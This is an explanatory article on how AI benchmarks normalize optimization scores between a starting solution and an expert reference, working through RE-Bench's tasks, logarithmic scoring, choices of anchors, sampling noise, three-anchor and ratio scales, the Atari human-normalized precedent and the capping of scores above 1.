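# Normalizing optimization scores between a starting solution and an expert reference

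## The formula and the seven RE-Bench tasks

Score normalization rescales the results of different tests to a common scale so that evaluators can compare and average them. In AI testing, it matters most for tasks without an answer key. The system receives a working solution, such as a script that trains a language model, and has to improve a measurable quantity, like the script's running time. A widely used scale gives the starting solution a score of 0 and a human expert's solution a score of 1. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses this scale for RE-Bench, its benchmark of machine learning research engineering.

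### Open-ended tasks and their raw results

An open-ended optimization task consists of a starting solution, which works but can be improved, and a raw metric, which measures the solution in the task's own units. The system changes the solution within the rules and a time limit, and its result is the final value of the raw metric. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) deliberately sets no pass mark. Its 26 engineering tasks range from speeding up database engines to designing an electric aircraft. On all of them, a solution can pass every correctness check and still have room to improve, so the system has to judge for itself when the work is done.

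METR had a similar aim. Neev Parikh of METR said in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the organisation wanted tasks with a "high ceiling", on which even a very strong solver could keep improving. It also wanted solvers to be able to make some progress early and with little effort, because an evaluator would learn very little from a table full of zeros.

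Such tasks produce results in seconds, percentages and units of loss (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better). Averaging these raw numbers is meaningless, because the ranking of systems can depend on the choice of units. Suppose system A reduces a script's running time to 150 seconds and a model's loss to 9, while system B reduces them to 160 seconds and 3. Lower is better on both tasks, so A appears to win with a mean of 79.5 against B's 81.5. In minutes, the running times are 2.5 for A and about 2.67 for B, so the means become 5.75 and about 2.83, and B wins. The ranking changes because running time dominates the mean when it is measured in seconds. Adding a task scored as a percentage where higher is better would make the problem worse, because neither a higher nor a lower mean would then be clearly better.

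Evaluators therefore rescale scores before averaging them. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which studies whether research agents learn from one task to the next, puts every metric on a scale from 0 to 1 before averaging across unlike tasks. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), which presents test environments for AI systems that make discoveries, does the same because raw magnitudes are hard to compare across tasks.

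### The formula

Write x for the result that the system achieved, b for the result of the starting solution and r for the result of the reference solution, the one that an expert wrote. The normalized score s is

s = (x − b) / (r − b)

The numerator is the distance the system moved from the start. The denominator, called the gap, is the distance the expert moved. So s is the system's progress as a multiple of the expert's. The results b and r anchor the scale, since x = b gives s = 0 and x = r gives s = 1 on every task.

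The formula needs no adjustment when lower is better. Suppose a script takes 200 seconds at the start and 100 seconds after the expert's work, and a system gets it to 150 seconds. The numerator is 150 − 200 = −50 and the denominator is 100 − 200 = −100, so the minus signs cancel and the score is 0.5. If the system had instead slowed the script to 220 seconds, the numerator would be +20, the denominator would still be −100, and the score would be −0.2.

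*AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents tune the settings of training runs, nevertheless converts all metrics to the same direction before applying the formula. Flipping a metric's sign makes the code easier to read and doesn't change the scores, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by −1. The formula is undefined when the expert and the starting solution score the same, because the denominator is then zero. An audit in AgentHPOBench excludes such cases.

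### RE-Bench

RE-Bench contains seven tasks. For each task, the notes in the code repository (METR, *RE-Bench*, 2024) list a starting score and the score of an "official solution", which is the reference solution. The table gives both scores, with the raw figure in brackets where METR takes a logarithm.

| Task | What METR scores | Better | Starting score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
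| Optimize an LLM Foundry fine-tuning script | log of the running time | lower | 5.6 (272 s) | 4.54 (94 s) |
| Optimize a GPU kernel | log of the running time | lower | 1.56 (4.76 ms) | 0.47 (1.6 ms) |
| Fix a corrupted embedding | log(loss − 1.5) | lower | 2.2 (loss 10.5) | 0.26 (loss 2.8) |
| Build a language model from restricted parts | log(loss − 1.5) | lower | 1.81 (loss 7.64) | 1.13 (loss 4.6) |
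| Predict the best settings through a scaling law | combination of the loss at the chosen settings and the error in the predicted loss | higher | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Fine-tune GPT-2 into a chatbot | share of comparisons won | higher | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Build scaffolding for Rust contest problems | share of problems solved | higher | 0.00 | 0.13 |

In the LLM Foundry task, the system receives a script that fine-tunes (further trains) a language model on 1,000 data points, and must make it faster without changing what it does. METR checks that the script still produces a trained model, because a script that skipped the training would be the fastest. Another RE-Bench task involves a kernel, a small program that runs directly on a graphics processor. The kernel computes a prefix sum (a running total), and the solver has to arrange its memory and arithmetic to waste as little hardware time as possible.

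In the embedding task, the solver starts with a language model whose embedding table, the part that turns words into numbers, is scrambled, and tries to recover as much of the model's original ability to predict web text as possible. In the restricted task, the solver builds a text-predicting model from a short list of permitted operations, which excludes division and exponentiation. In the scaling-law task, the solver looks for the best trade-off between a model's size and its number of training steps at a large computing budget, but can run experiments with at most one fiftieth of that budget.

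For the chatbot task, another language model, Llama-3-8b, judges the fine-tuned GPT-2's answers against those of two other versions of GPT-2. The raw metric is the fine-tuned model's average win rate. On the Rust task, the solver writes prompts and supporting code that help an older model, GPT-3.5, solve as many as possible of 175 held-out programming contest problems.

RE-Bench averages can cover different sets of tasks. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) leaves the scaling-law task out of its average because models often did well on it by lucky guesses, and METR's practice of taking the best of several attempts rewards luck. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers five tasks, omitting the chatbot and Rust tasks, which need internet access.

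METR has also converted scores on these tasks to pass or fail so that they can be used alongside ordinary pass-or-fail tasks. It first counted a score of 0.8 or more as a success, then in *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) replaced that common threshold with a separate one for each task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a database page that draws on METR's published run logs, lists success rates of this kind: 0.97 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0 for GPT-4o. A success rate of 0.97 means that 97% of runs cleared a threshold, whereas a normalized score of 0.97 would mean a result just short of the expert's.

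### The logarithms in the table

METR takes the logarithm of four of the seven metrics, the two running times and the two losses, before normalizing. The bracketed figures in the table show that these are natural logarithms. The logarithm of 272 is 5.6, and for the embedding task 10.5 − 1.5 = 9, whose logarithm is 2.2. METR then uses these logarithms as x, b and r. Between the anchors, equal steps in the score therefore correspond to equal ratios of running time, or of loss minus 1.5, rather than equal numbers of seconds or units of loss.

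According to METR's repository notes, the score is logarithmic, so on a task where the expert halved the running time, a score of 0.5 means the time fell by about 29%. This is easy to miss. In the podcast, the host, Nathan Labenz, asked Parikh whether the score was a straight line between the two running times, which would make the reduction 25%, and Parikh loosely agreed. Anyone converting a RE-Bench score back into seconds has to account for the logarithm.

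### Reading a score

The Rust task is the simplest to work through because METR scores it without a logarithm and the starting solution solves no problems. With b = 0% and r = 13%, the normalized score is the share of problems solved divided by 13%.

- 0% solved: (0 − 0) / (13 − 0) = 0
- 6.5% solved: (6.5 − 0) / (13 − 0) = 0.5
- 13% solved: (13 − 0) / (13 − 0) = 1
- 26% solved: (26 − 0) / (13 − 0) = 2

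Each additional problem solved, out of 175, adds about 0.044 to the score. A system that scores 1 matches the reference solution, which still fails on 87% of the problems.

For the chatbot, b is not zero, so the subtraction changes the score. A normalized score of 0.5 corresponds to a win rate of 0.695, halfway between 0.54 and 0.85, not a 50% win rate. A chatbot that wins half of its comparisons scores (0.50 − 0.54) / (0.85 − 0.54), or about −0.13.

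A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution. A system that submits the starting solution unchanged scores 0, apart from measurement noise. Before accepting a task, Cole and colleagues verified that the unchanged starting solution earned the expected score on the specified hardware. A score of 0 does not indicate how good the starting solution is. The starting solution solves no problems on the Rust task, but on the LLM Foundry task it is a script that already works.

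A score of 1 means the system matched the reference solution. According to Parikh, the task's designer usually wrote that solution, as an expert in the field working hard for a few days or perhaps a week. METR says it took much more than eight hours of work. The 61 experts METR recruited averaged 0.64 in eight-hour runs, so a score of 1 is well above what they typically reached in a working day.

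A score above 1 means the system has beaten the reference solution. The formula doesn't cap scores at 1, and Parikh noted that people with particular skill or the right insight sometimes scored higher. A score of 2 means twice the expert's progress from the starting solution, measured in the quantity the formula uses. On the Rust task, that means solving 26% of problems. On the LLM Foundry task, where the quantity is the logarithm of running time, it means a running time of about 32 seconds.

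A negative score means that the system's result is worse than the starting solution. The Rust task cannot produce one, because no system can solve fewer than zero problems, but on the other tasks a slower script or a higher loss is enough. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) describe a run in which Nova Premier attempted the restricted language model task, fixed a series of errors in loading the model's weights and ended with a loss of about 7.84. METR's starting solution has a loss of 7.64. With METR's logarithm, the result is about 1.85, the start 1.81 and the reference 1.13, which gives a score of about −0.05. Krishna and colleagues do not give a normalized score, and they regard the loss as consistent with the baseline. That is a fair interpretation, because −0.05 is so close to zero that a slightly different test setup could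 account for it.

The same model's submission for the embedding task crashed during evaluation, and the score came back as "not a number". The formula gives no s without an x, so the evaluator has to decide what score to give a failed submission. Cole and colleagues set a floor for each of their tasks and assign it to missing, invalid and rule-breaking submissions.

### Results below the start

Evaluators also differ in how they score a valid result that is worse than the starting solution. Cole and colleagues raise its score to 0, as does *FML-bench* (2026), a study of how AI research agents search for better solutions. AgentHPOBench keeps negative scores down to −1 and sets lower ones to −1. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses a weaker and a stronger model as the two anchors, leaves scores below 0 and above 1 unchanged.

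METR's repository notes and its two DeepSeek reports define what RE-Bench scores of 0 and 1 mean, but they contain no rule that raises negative scores to 0. Cole and colleagues compare their own scale to RE-Bench's normalized score, but the similarity is in the two anchors and is poor evidence that METR also raises negative scores to 0. It is therefore unclear whether Nova Premier's −0.05 would enter a RE-Bench average as −0.05 or as 0.

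The choice of floor matters less for METR in practice than it seems. For the DeepSeek models, METR ran each task several times and kept the best result, counting two 30-minute runs as one hour of work and four as two hours. A run that damages the starting solution therefore counts only if every other run in its group did at least as much damage. The floor can shift the mean noticeably when a benchmark averages all runs, as Cole and colleagues do, because without it one run at −3 would cancel three runs that matched the expert.

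### Changes of unit and changes of shape

The formula cures the fault in the example of systems A and B. Suppose an evaluator changes the unit of the raw metric, so that every value x becomes c·x + d, where c and d are fixed numbers and c is not zero. The score is then

(c·x + d − c·b − d) / (c·r + d − c·b − d) = c·(x − b) / (c·(r − b)) = s

Subtraction cancels d, and division cancels c. Converting seconds to minutes is the case c = 1/60 and d = 0, so the script that went from 200 to 150 seconds, against the expert's 100, still scores 0.5 in minutes. Percentages and fractions also give the same score. Switching from lower-is-better to higher-is-better is the case c = −1.

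With the LLM Foundry anchors for running time and the embedding task's anchors for loss, A scores 0.56 on running time and 0.09 on loss, with a mean of 0.33. B scores 0.50 and 0.93, with a mean of 0.71. B's lead is the same whether running time is measured in seconds, minutes or hours.

This holds even though METR first takes the logarithm of the running time. Switching from minutes to seconds adds a constant, the logarithm of 60, to every logged time, and that constant drops out like any other d. Switching from natural logarithms to base 10 multiplies every value by the same number, which drops out like any other c. So the scores don't depend on the units in METR's notes, which list the kernel in milliseconds and the fine-tuning script in seconds.

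Taking the logarithm can change the score, because a logarithm squeezes large values together and spreads small ones apart, which no choice of c and d reproduces. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that design learning algorithms, one submission lowered perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2. Perplexity measures a language model's uncertainty about the next word, and its best possible value is 1. With 1 as the upper anchor, the submission covered 71% of the distance in raw perplexity but only 30% after a logarithm. The AI4AI-Bench scoring rule uses the 30% figure.

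METR also subtracts 1.5 from the loss before taking the logarithm, which changes the normalized scores. On the embedding task, a loss of 5 scores about 0.49 with METR's formula, but would score 0.56 if METR took the logarithm of the loss alone. Subtracting 1.5 from a plain loss would not affect the scores, because the constant would cancel in the normalization.

Taking the logarithm of the loss doesn't change the ranking on a single task, because a smaller number always has a smaller logarithm. It changes only the size of each system's lead. FML-bench uses this property for a second measure, a pairwise win rate, which counts how often one agent's raw result is strictly better than another's on the same task and so is unaffected by a logarithm. The mean of normalized scores depends on the size of each lead, so changing the scale on one task can reorder the systems in the average.

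## Which solutions to use as 0 and 1

The formula works with any two raw results as anchors, as long as they differ, but the choice decides what the score measures. One of the ten tasks in *AI4AI-Bench* makes a good test case. The system receives a repository of code that trains a reward model, a model that scores other models' answers, and has to improve the training. The raw metric is the percentage of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Guessing gets 50%, the repository's own code gets 74.9%, and the maximum is 100%. Of 29 submissions, the best reached 77.1% and the worst 38.3%. The best submission can score almost anything, depending on the anchors:

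| Anchor for 0 | Anchor for 1 | Score of the 77.1% result |
|---|---|---|
| Repository's code (74.9%) | Optimum (100%) | 0.09 |
| Guessing (50%) | Optimum (100%) | 0.54 |
| Worst submission (38.3%) | Optimum (100%) | 0.63 |
| Guessing (50%) | Repository's code (74.9%) | 1.09 |

The same reward model can score 0.09 or 1.09, depending on which solutions are used as 0 and 1. It scores 0.09 if the existing code is 0 and a perfect reward model is 1, because it closed 9% of the distance between them. It scores 1.09 if guessing is 0 and the existing code is 1, because its improvement over guessing was 9% larger than the existing code's.

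### Choices for 0

RE-Bench gives the supplied starting solution a score of 0, so its scores measure how much the system improved that solution and depend on how good the starting solution was. For example, a system that cuts the LLM Foundry script's running time from METR's starting 272 seconds to 160 seconds scores 0.50. If METR had supplied a script that already ran in 200 seconds, the same final script would score 0.30, because the system would have contributed less of the improvement.

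Other evaluators set 0 at a result that takes no skill, such as random play in a game or guessing on a two-way choice. *Apodex Discovery* uses "a trivial baseline". The score then measures total ability rather than progress. This suits a test that supplies no code, but when a test does supply code, the system gets credit for it. In the reward model task, if guessing were 0 and the optimum 1, a system that returned the repository unchanged would score 0.50.

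An uninformative zero usually follows from the metric, so nobody has to write a solution to establish it. But some metrics, such as running time, have no uninformative value, because a script can be arbitrarily slow. *AI4AI-Bench* lists the uninformative value as infinite for two of its ten metrics.

A third option is to set 0 at the worst result any system has produced. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes this choice in AIRS-Bench, a suite of 20 machine learning tasks that has no starting solutions because it supplies no baseline code. This zero point changes whenever a new agent does worse than all the earlier ones.

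The reward model submissions show how far the zero point can move when the worst result sets it. The worst result, 38.3%, is worse than guessing and came from Claude Sonnet 5 at one of its settings. Without it, the worst result is 64.4%, and the best submission scores (77.1 − 64.4) / (100 − 64.4), or 0.36. Including the 38.3% result raises the same submission's score to 0.63. Every other score on the task rises too, and the leads between systems shrink to 58% of their former size.

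Shrinking the leads on one task can change the ranking by average score. A second task in the same benchmark is scored by the share of prompts on which a model follows all the instructions, with a worst result of 0.400 and an optimum of 1. Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort got 71.5% on the reward model task and 0.400 on the instruction task, while GPT-5.6 Terra at maximum effort got 66.9% and 0.460. Without the 38.3% result on the reward model task, Sonnet 5 leads with a mean normalized score of 0.100 against 0.085. With that result, Terra leads with 0.282 against 0.269. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the worst result as of a set date, but later entrants can then score below 0.

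### Choices for 1

When an expert's solution is set to 1, as in RE-Bench, the score measures the system against one person's work, which may be far from the best possible, as it was on the Rust task.

A published record sets a standard that reflects the work of many research groups. AIRS-Bench uses the most recent public record at the time of its release, so a score of 1 means matching the state of the art on that date. Such a standard can quickly become outdated. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on an AI research agent, lists a best result of 0.281 on a code generation task for which the benchmark's record is 0.187.

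*AI4AI-Bench* uses the third candidate, the best value the metric can take. The score is then the share of conceivable improvement that the system achieved. It cannot exceed 1, and it does not depend on any expert's skill. However, the optimum may be unreachable. For example, a perplexity of 1 would require a model to predict every next word with certainty, which is impossible for ordinary text. The optimum also doesn't work for running time on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of zero seconds is minus infinity. The gap would be infinite, so every finite improvement would score 0.

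Evaluators can also score the human result like any other entrant instead of using it as an anchor. *MLS-Bench* (2026) does this with the best human baseline on each task, which averages 42.6 across 12 research areas. Claude Opus 4.6 averages 28.1 on its first test. If someone later finds a better human solution, evaluators can update the human score without rescoring the systems.

### How errors in the anchors affect the score

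Anchors are measurements, and measurements can be wrong. Differentiating the formula shows how much an error in each anchor matters. The derivative ds/db is the change in the score per unit of change in the starting result b, with the system's result x and the reference r held constant. Since b appears in both the numerator and the denominator, the quotient rule gives

ds/db = [−(r − b) + (x − b)] / (r − b)² = (x − r) / (r − b)²

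The reference appears only in the denominator, so

ds/dr = −(x − b) / (r − b)²

Substituting s for (x − b) / (r − b) makes both easier to read:

ds/db = −(1 − s) / (r − b)

ds/dr = −s / (r − b)

An error in the starting result has little effect on the score of a system close to the expert's level, and none on the score of a system that matches it. The effect of an error in the reference is proportional to the score, so it is zero at a score of 0 and twice as large at a score of 2 as at a score of 1.

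For example, the table gives the Rust task's scores with the anchors in METR's notes, then with the starting result one percentage point higher, then with the reference one point higher.

| Problems solved | Anchors 0% and 13% | Anchors 1% and 13% | Anchors 0% and 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 6.5% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 13% | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 26% | 2 | 2.08 | 1.86 |

The derivatives hold for small errors. An error of any size in the reference multiplies every score on the task by exactly the old gap divided by the new one, which is 13/14 in the last column. Such an error cannot reorder the systems on that task, but it changes how much their differences there count in an average.

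### Small gaps and sampling noise

Both derivatives have the gap in the denominator, and so does ds/dx = 1 / (r − b). A small gap therefore magnifies errors in the system's result as well as in the anchors.

The Rust task has a gap of only 13 percentage points and a test set of 175 problems. If these problems are a random sample from a larger pool, a solution that would solve 13% of the pool has a standard error of

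√(0.13 × 0.87 / 175) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 percentage points. Dividing by the gap of 0.13 gives about 0.2 on the normalized scale. A system exactly as good as the expert's solution would thus score between about 0.6 and 1.4 in 95% of such samples.

The reference is also a measurement, with the same standard error. If the system and the expert had been tested on separate samples of problems, the combined error would be about 0.28 at a score of 1 and about 0.47 at a score of 2. On a shared set, part of the error cancels because an unusually hard set lowers both results. Rounding adds a little more uncertainty. In a single run, the 0.13 in METR's notes could mean 22 or 23 problems solved out of 175, so a system that solved 46 would score 2.09 or 2.00.

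A larger gap between the starting solution and the expert reference would make normalized scores less noisy. If the expert had solved half of the problems, the standard error would rise to 3.8 points in raw terms but fall to 0.08 on the normalized scale. With the 13% reference, an evaluator would need about 2,700 problems to reduce the normalized error to 0.05. Capping scores at 1 hides the noise above the cap but doesn't reduce the noise below it.

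### A scale with three anchors

*AI4AI-Bench* assigns 0 to an uninformative model, 0.1 to the training algorithm in the supplied repository, and 1 to the optimum. Each system has four hours on one GPU to rewrite the algorithm. The evaluators then run its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and measure the result on a test the system could never query. They run the repository's original code through the same procedure to set the 0.1 anchor.

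With u for the uninformative result, b for the repository's result and o for the optimum, the score is

- 0.1 × (x − u) / (b − u), if the result is no better than the repository's
- 0.1 + 0.9 × (x − b) / (o − b), if it is better

The evaluators limit scores to between 0 and 1 and give 0 to a submission that produces no model. For the perplexity task, they apply the formula to the negative logarithm of the metric. The table gives the anchors in raw units, and the best result on each task with its score.

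| What the system improves | Uninformative | Repository | Optimum | Best result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model (share of samples passing all tests) | 0 | 0.127 | 1 | 0.138 | 0.111 |
| Player of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (share of boards solved) | 0 | 0.170 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Small maths model (share of answers correct) | 0 | 0.436 | 1 | 0.449 | 0.121 |
| Reward model (% of pairs ranked correctly) | 50 | 74.9 | 100 | 77.1 | 0.179 |
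| Instruction following (share of prompts) | 0 | 0.424 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.409 |
| Image generator (aesthetic score) | −12.76 | 5.84 | 23.23 | 17.7 | 0.714 |
| Removal of learned facts (balanced score) | 0 | 0.887 | 2.08 | 1.03 | 0.207 |
| Molecule generator (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) | ∞ | 65.8 | 0 | 63.7 | 0.129 |
| Average of 72 image classifiers (accuracy) | 0 | 0.686 | 1 | 0.701 | 0.143 |
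| Pruned language model (perplexity, lower is better) | ∞ | 53.4 | 1 | 13.0 | 0.420 |

The lower branch of the formula is undefined when the uninformative value is infinite. On those two tasks, the published scores match 0.1 × b / x for results worse than the repository's.

The benchmark scores the original repository at 0.1 so that the score can also serve as a training reward. Many submissions are worse than the code they started from, and the range from 0 to 0.1 separates narrow misses from complete failures, which a pass-or-fail score would treat alike.

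It also penalizes results worse than the repository's only lightly. On the reward model task, a percentage point above the repository's result raises the score about nine times as much as a point below lowers it. A submission that produces no model scores only 0.1 less than one that leaves the code alone. A rewrite with a one-in-five chance of scoring 0.6, and no working model otherwise, averages 0.12, which is more than the 0.1 for leaving the code alone.

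*AI4AI-Bench* tested six systems, each a model and the software that runs it, in 29 configurations. The mean score over all 290 attempts was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, and its best configuration averaged 0.288. In 124 attempts the score was below 0.1, which means the system made the repository worse or returned no working model.

An average score of 0.166 means the systems covered about 7% of the distance from the repository to the optimum, since (0.166 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.073. A reader used to RE-Bench could easily misread it as about a sixth. The conversion is approximate because results below the repository follow the other branch of the scoring formula. The table below instead rescores each published result with the repository at 0 and the optimum at 1, and sets results worse than the repository to 0.

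| System | Published mean | Mean with the repository at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.250 | 0.169 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.191 | 0.107 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.174 | 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.145 | 0.061 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.135 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.117 | 0.035 |
| All attempts | 0.166 | 0.084 |

The order is the same, but Opus 5's mean is nearly five times Luna's instead of about twice. In the second column, a system that broke the code also gets the same score as one that changed nothing. Without the floor, the 38.3% reward model would score −1.46, which would lower Sonnet 5's mean of 0.061 by about 0.03.

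Setting the optimum as 1 keeps the gap between the anchors wide, so noise affects the scores less. In one submission's own comparison on the image classifier task, a plain average of the classifiers had an accuracy of 0.6880, and the best alternative tried had 0.7025. Using these two results as the anchors would give a gap of 0.0145. The final test has 10,000 images, so the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.005, roughly a third of that gap. With the optimum at 1, the same error moves the score by little more than 0.01.

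The drawback of using an expert reference as 1 is that scores on some tasks stay close to 0. Several systems solved every Sokoban board, and so scored 1, by training the model to imitate the moves of an optimal solver. On the coding task, the best of 29 attempts scored 0.111. Nobody knows how much closer to the reference a model of that size could get, so the low score reflects weak submissions and perhaps also an unattainable target.

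### Dividing by the expert's result

*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no starting solution. Its 31 tasks come from paid projects in operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like schedules and routes. The projects were worth $3.68 million in total. The system receives the client's original materials and can question a simulated client. The reference is the solution that experts delivered and the client accepted.

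When the goal is to maximize a quantity, the quality score is the system's value divided by the expert's. When the goal is to minimize one, such as cost, the score is the expert's value divided by the system's. A score of 1 again means matching the expert, but 0 now corresponds to a value of zero or an infinite cost. A plan that breaks any of the client's hard constraints scores 0 regardless of its cost, because the client can't use it.

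A ratio score, unlike a gap score, doesn't give the starting solution a 0, and it changes when a constant is added to every cost. Suppose a simple rule produces delivery routes costing $120,000, an expert gets the cost down to $100,000, and a system reaches $105,000. With the simple rule as the starting solution, the system's gap score is 0.75. Its ratio, the expert's cost divided by the system's, is 0.95, and the simple rule's ratio is 0.83. Adding a fixed $100,000 for the vehicles to all three costs raises the system's ratio to 0.98 but leaves its gap score at 0.75, because the constant cancels when one cost is subtracted from another. Wang and colleagues rescale some objectives before dividing, a choice that affects the score.

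But the ratio avoids dividing by a small gap, so an error of 1% in the expert's value changes the score by about 1%, no matter how little the expert improved on simpler methods.

Across the 11 models that Wang and colleagues tested, average quality on valid plans ranged from 96.9% to 101.0% of the expert's, with five models above 100%. The range is narrow partly because a ratio to the expert's quality puts mediocre and excellent plans close together. Each model's average also covers only the tasks for which it produced a valid plan, so the averages describe different sets of tasks.

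The models differed much more in how often their plans were valid, from 45% to 88% of attempts. Grok 4.6 had the highest overall score, 0.87, with invalid plans counted as 0. It fell 13.45 points short of the expert, and 11.61 of those points came from invalid plans. The expert's score of 1 includes no such failures because the benchmark contains only solutions that clients had accepted.

### The Atari precedent

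The best-known use of a human reference in AI testing is a decade older than these benchmarks. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a system that learned to play 49 Atari 2600 games from the pixels on the screen. Points aren't comparable across games, so they needed a common scale. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, they used the formula for s as a percentage, with random play at 0% and a professional human games tester at 100%.

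Researchers adopted this scale widely and began to describe agents that scored above 100% as superhuman.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) objected that the tester was far from the best human players. World records were available for 58 of the 61 games it considered. On the scale from random play (0%) to the tester (100%), the records had a median of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%. Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, had a median of 200% and a mean of 800%.

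On a game where the record is 4,400%, using the record instead of the tester as the upper reference divides every score by 44. An agent at 200%, apparently twice as good as a human, drops to about 4.5%. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also called for world records as the reference and collected them for all 57 games of the usual test set. By then, researchers had claimed superhuman performance for agents that beat the ordinary human baseline on all 57.

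The older convention is still used despite the criticism. *ANO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a training method for such agents, takes most of its random and human scores from the 2015 work. For three games it uses figures from another paper, including human scores of 3,000 for both Elevator Action and Air Raid and 4,000 for Carnival. Keeping the old anchors is useful because researchers can compare a new agent with ten years of earlier results, even if the anchors are a poor measure of the best human play.

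The old anchors still produce extreme scores. The new method's mean over 40 games is 3.86, but its interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, is 0.935. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high mean to a few games with very large scores.

They also use the formula for simulated robots, where no human can set the standard. A score of 1 there means matching an agent trained with TD3, a learning algorithm published in 2018. The TD3 results come from one earlier paper and most of the random scores from another, so any difference between the test setups causes an error in the 0 or 1 reference, and therefore in the normalized score.

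### What makes a reference strong or weak

The Atari tester was a professional, so a job title is a poor guide to how strong a reference is. The task designers who wrote most of RE-Bench's reference solutions had thought about where to find improvements before anyone else saw the task, so an equally skilled outsider might well produce a weaker reference in the same time.

The time experts are given also affects scores. METR's experts averaged 0.64 in eight hours. If they had scored 0.64 on every task and METR had set 1 at that level, each score would be about 56% higher, so a system that now scores 0.64 would score 1.

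Faster hardware can make a fixed reference time easier to beat. Suppose an evaluator runs the LLM Foundry task on a machine 20% faster than METR's but keeps the anchors of 272 and 94 seconds. The unchanged starting script now finishes in about 227 seconds and scores 0.17. Because the scale is logarithmic, every other submission gains the same 0.17. The evaluator can correct this by timing both anchor solutions again on the new machine. *AI4AI-Bench* avoids the problem by running the repository's code on the same hardware and with the same time limit as the submissions.

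A reference is also weaker when its author had a goal other than the metric. The consultants behind the operations research solutions had to satisfy a client, and the plan that did so may not have had the lowest possible cost. A system that searches for the lowest cost within the stated constraints can beat such a plan without being a better consultant. Published records tend to be harder to beat, because their authors usually worked to improve the same number that the benchmark uses. But they can make a system look worse than it is, since an evaluator's test may differ from the one the authors tuned for. *AI4AI-Bench* gives this as a reason for not using a published number as its baseline.

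Their own results show that a single rule for choosing anchors can produce uneven anchors across tasks. The repository for pruning a language model removes weights in one pass without further training, although the task's rules allow it. Of the 29 configurations, 27 beat its perplexity of 53.4, and the strongest reached about 13, some of them by adding that training. On the coding task, the repository already trains the model in a standard way, and only two configurations did measurably better.

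## Results better than the reference

A system that beats the expert scores above 1, but how far above it can go depends on the anchors. Write m for the best value the raw metric can take. The highest possible score on a task is

(m − b) / (r − b) = 1 + (m − r) / (r − b)

A normalized score can exceed 1 by at most the gap between the expert reference and the optimum, divided by the gap between the starting solution and the reference. This maximum is small when the reference is close to the optimum and large when the reference is weak.

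### Room above 1 on RE-Bench

With the anchors in METR's repository notes, a chatbot that won every comparison would score (1 − 0.54) / (0.85 − 0.54), or 1.48. Solving every Rust problem would give a score of 1 / 0.13, or 7.7. The table also lists the raw result needed for a score of 2 on each task.

| Task | Raw result for a score of 2 | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | win rate of 116%, which is impossible | 1.48 |
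| Rust problems | 26% solved | 7.7 |
| LLM Foundry script | 32 s | no limit |
| GPU kernel | 0.54 ms | no limit |
| Corrupted embedding | loss of 1.69 | no limit |
| Restricted language model | loss of 3.07 | no limit |
| Scaling law | 1.44 | not stated |

The four tasks with no upper limit on the score are the ones METR scores with a logarithm. The score grows without bound as a running time approaches zero or a loss approaches 1.5.

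These are the highest scores the arithmetic allows, but the practical limits are lower. GPT-3.5 has to write the Rust solutions no matter what scaffolding the solver builds around it, so a genuine score of 7.7 is unrealistic.

The same score above 1 represents different achievements on different tasks. A score of 1.4 on the chatbot task means a win rate of 97.4%, which is 83% of the way from the expert's result to a perfect one. On the Rust task, 1.4 means solving about 32 of the 175 problems, which is 6% of the way. The same raw result can also get different scores. A loss of 2.8 scores 1 on the embedding task, where the expert also reached 2.8, and about 2.3 on the restricted language model task, where the expert reached 4.6.

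Evaluators can leave the scale open above 1, cap it, or compress it so that scores approach a maximum without passing it.

### Open scales

An open scale uses the normalization formula unchanged, so it preserves all differences between results on a single task. Two systems that both beat the expert keep their order and the distance between them, and anyone who knows the starting result b and the reference result r can recover the raw result from the score s as x = b + s·(r − b).

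Without a cap on scores, one task can dominate the mean. Suppose one system solves 52% of the Rust problems, which scores 4, and scores 0.25 on each of the other six RE-Bench tasks. Its mean is 0.79. A system that scores 0.75 on all seven has a lower mean, although it made three times as much progress on six of them. Some scales, such as AIRS-Bench's, can produce infinite scores, and a single infinite score makes the mean infinite.

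### Capped scales

*AgentHPOBench*, published in July 2026, limits the score on each of its 30 tasks to the range from −1 to 1:

capped score = min{1, max{−1, s}}

The stated reason for limiting scores is to reduce the influence of tasks where the starting and reference results are close. Suppose a starting configuration classifies 90.0% of images correctly and the reference 90.5%. A configuration that reaches 92.0% scores 4, and one that drops to 87.0% scores −6. Over 30 tasks, a score of −6 lowers the agent's mean by 0.20, while a score of −1 lowers it by 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-5.5 on the benchmark by 0.10, so one such task could have decided which ranked higher.

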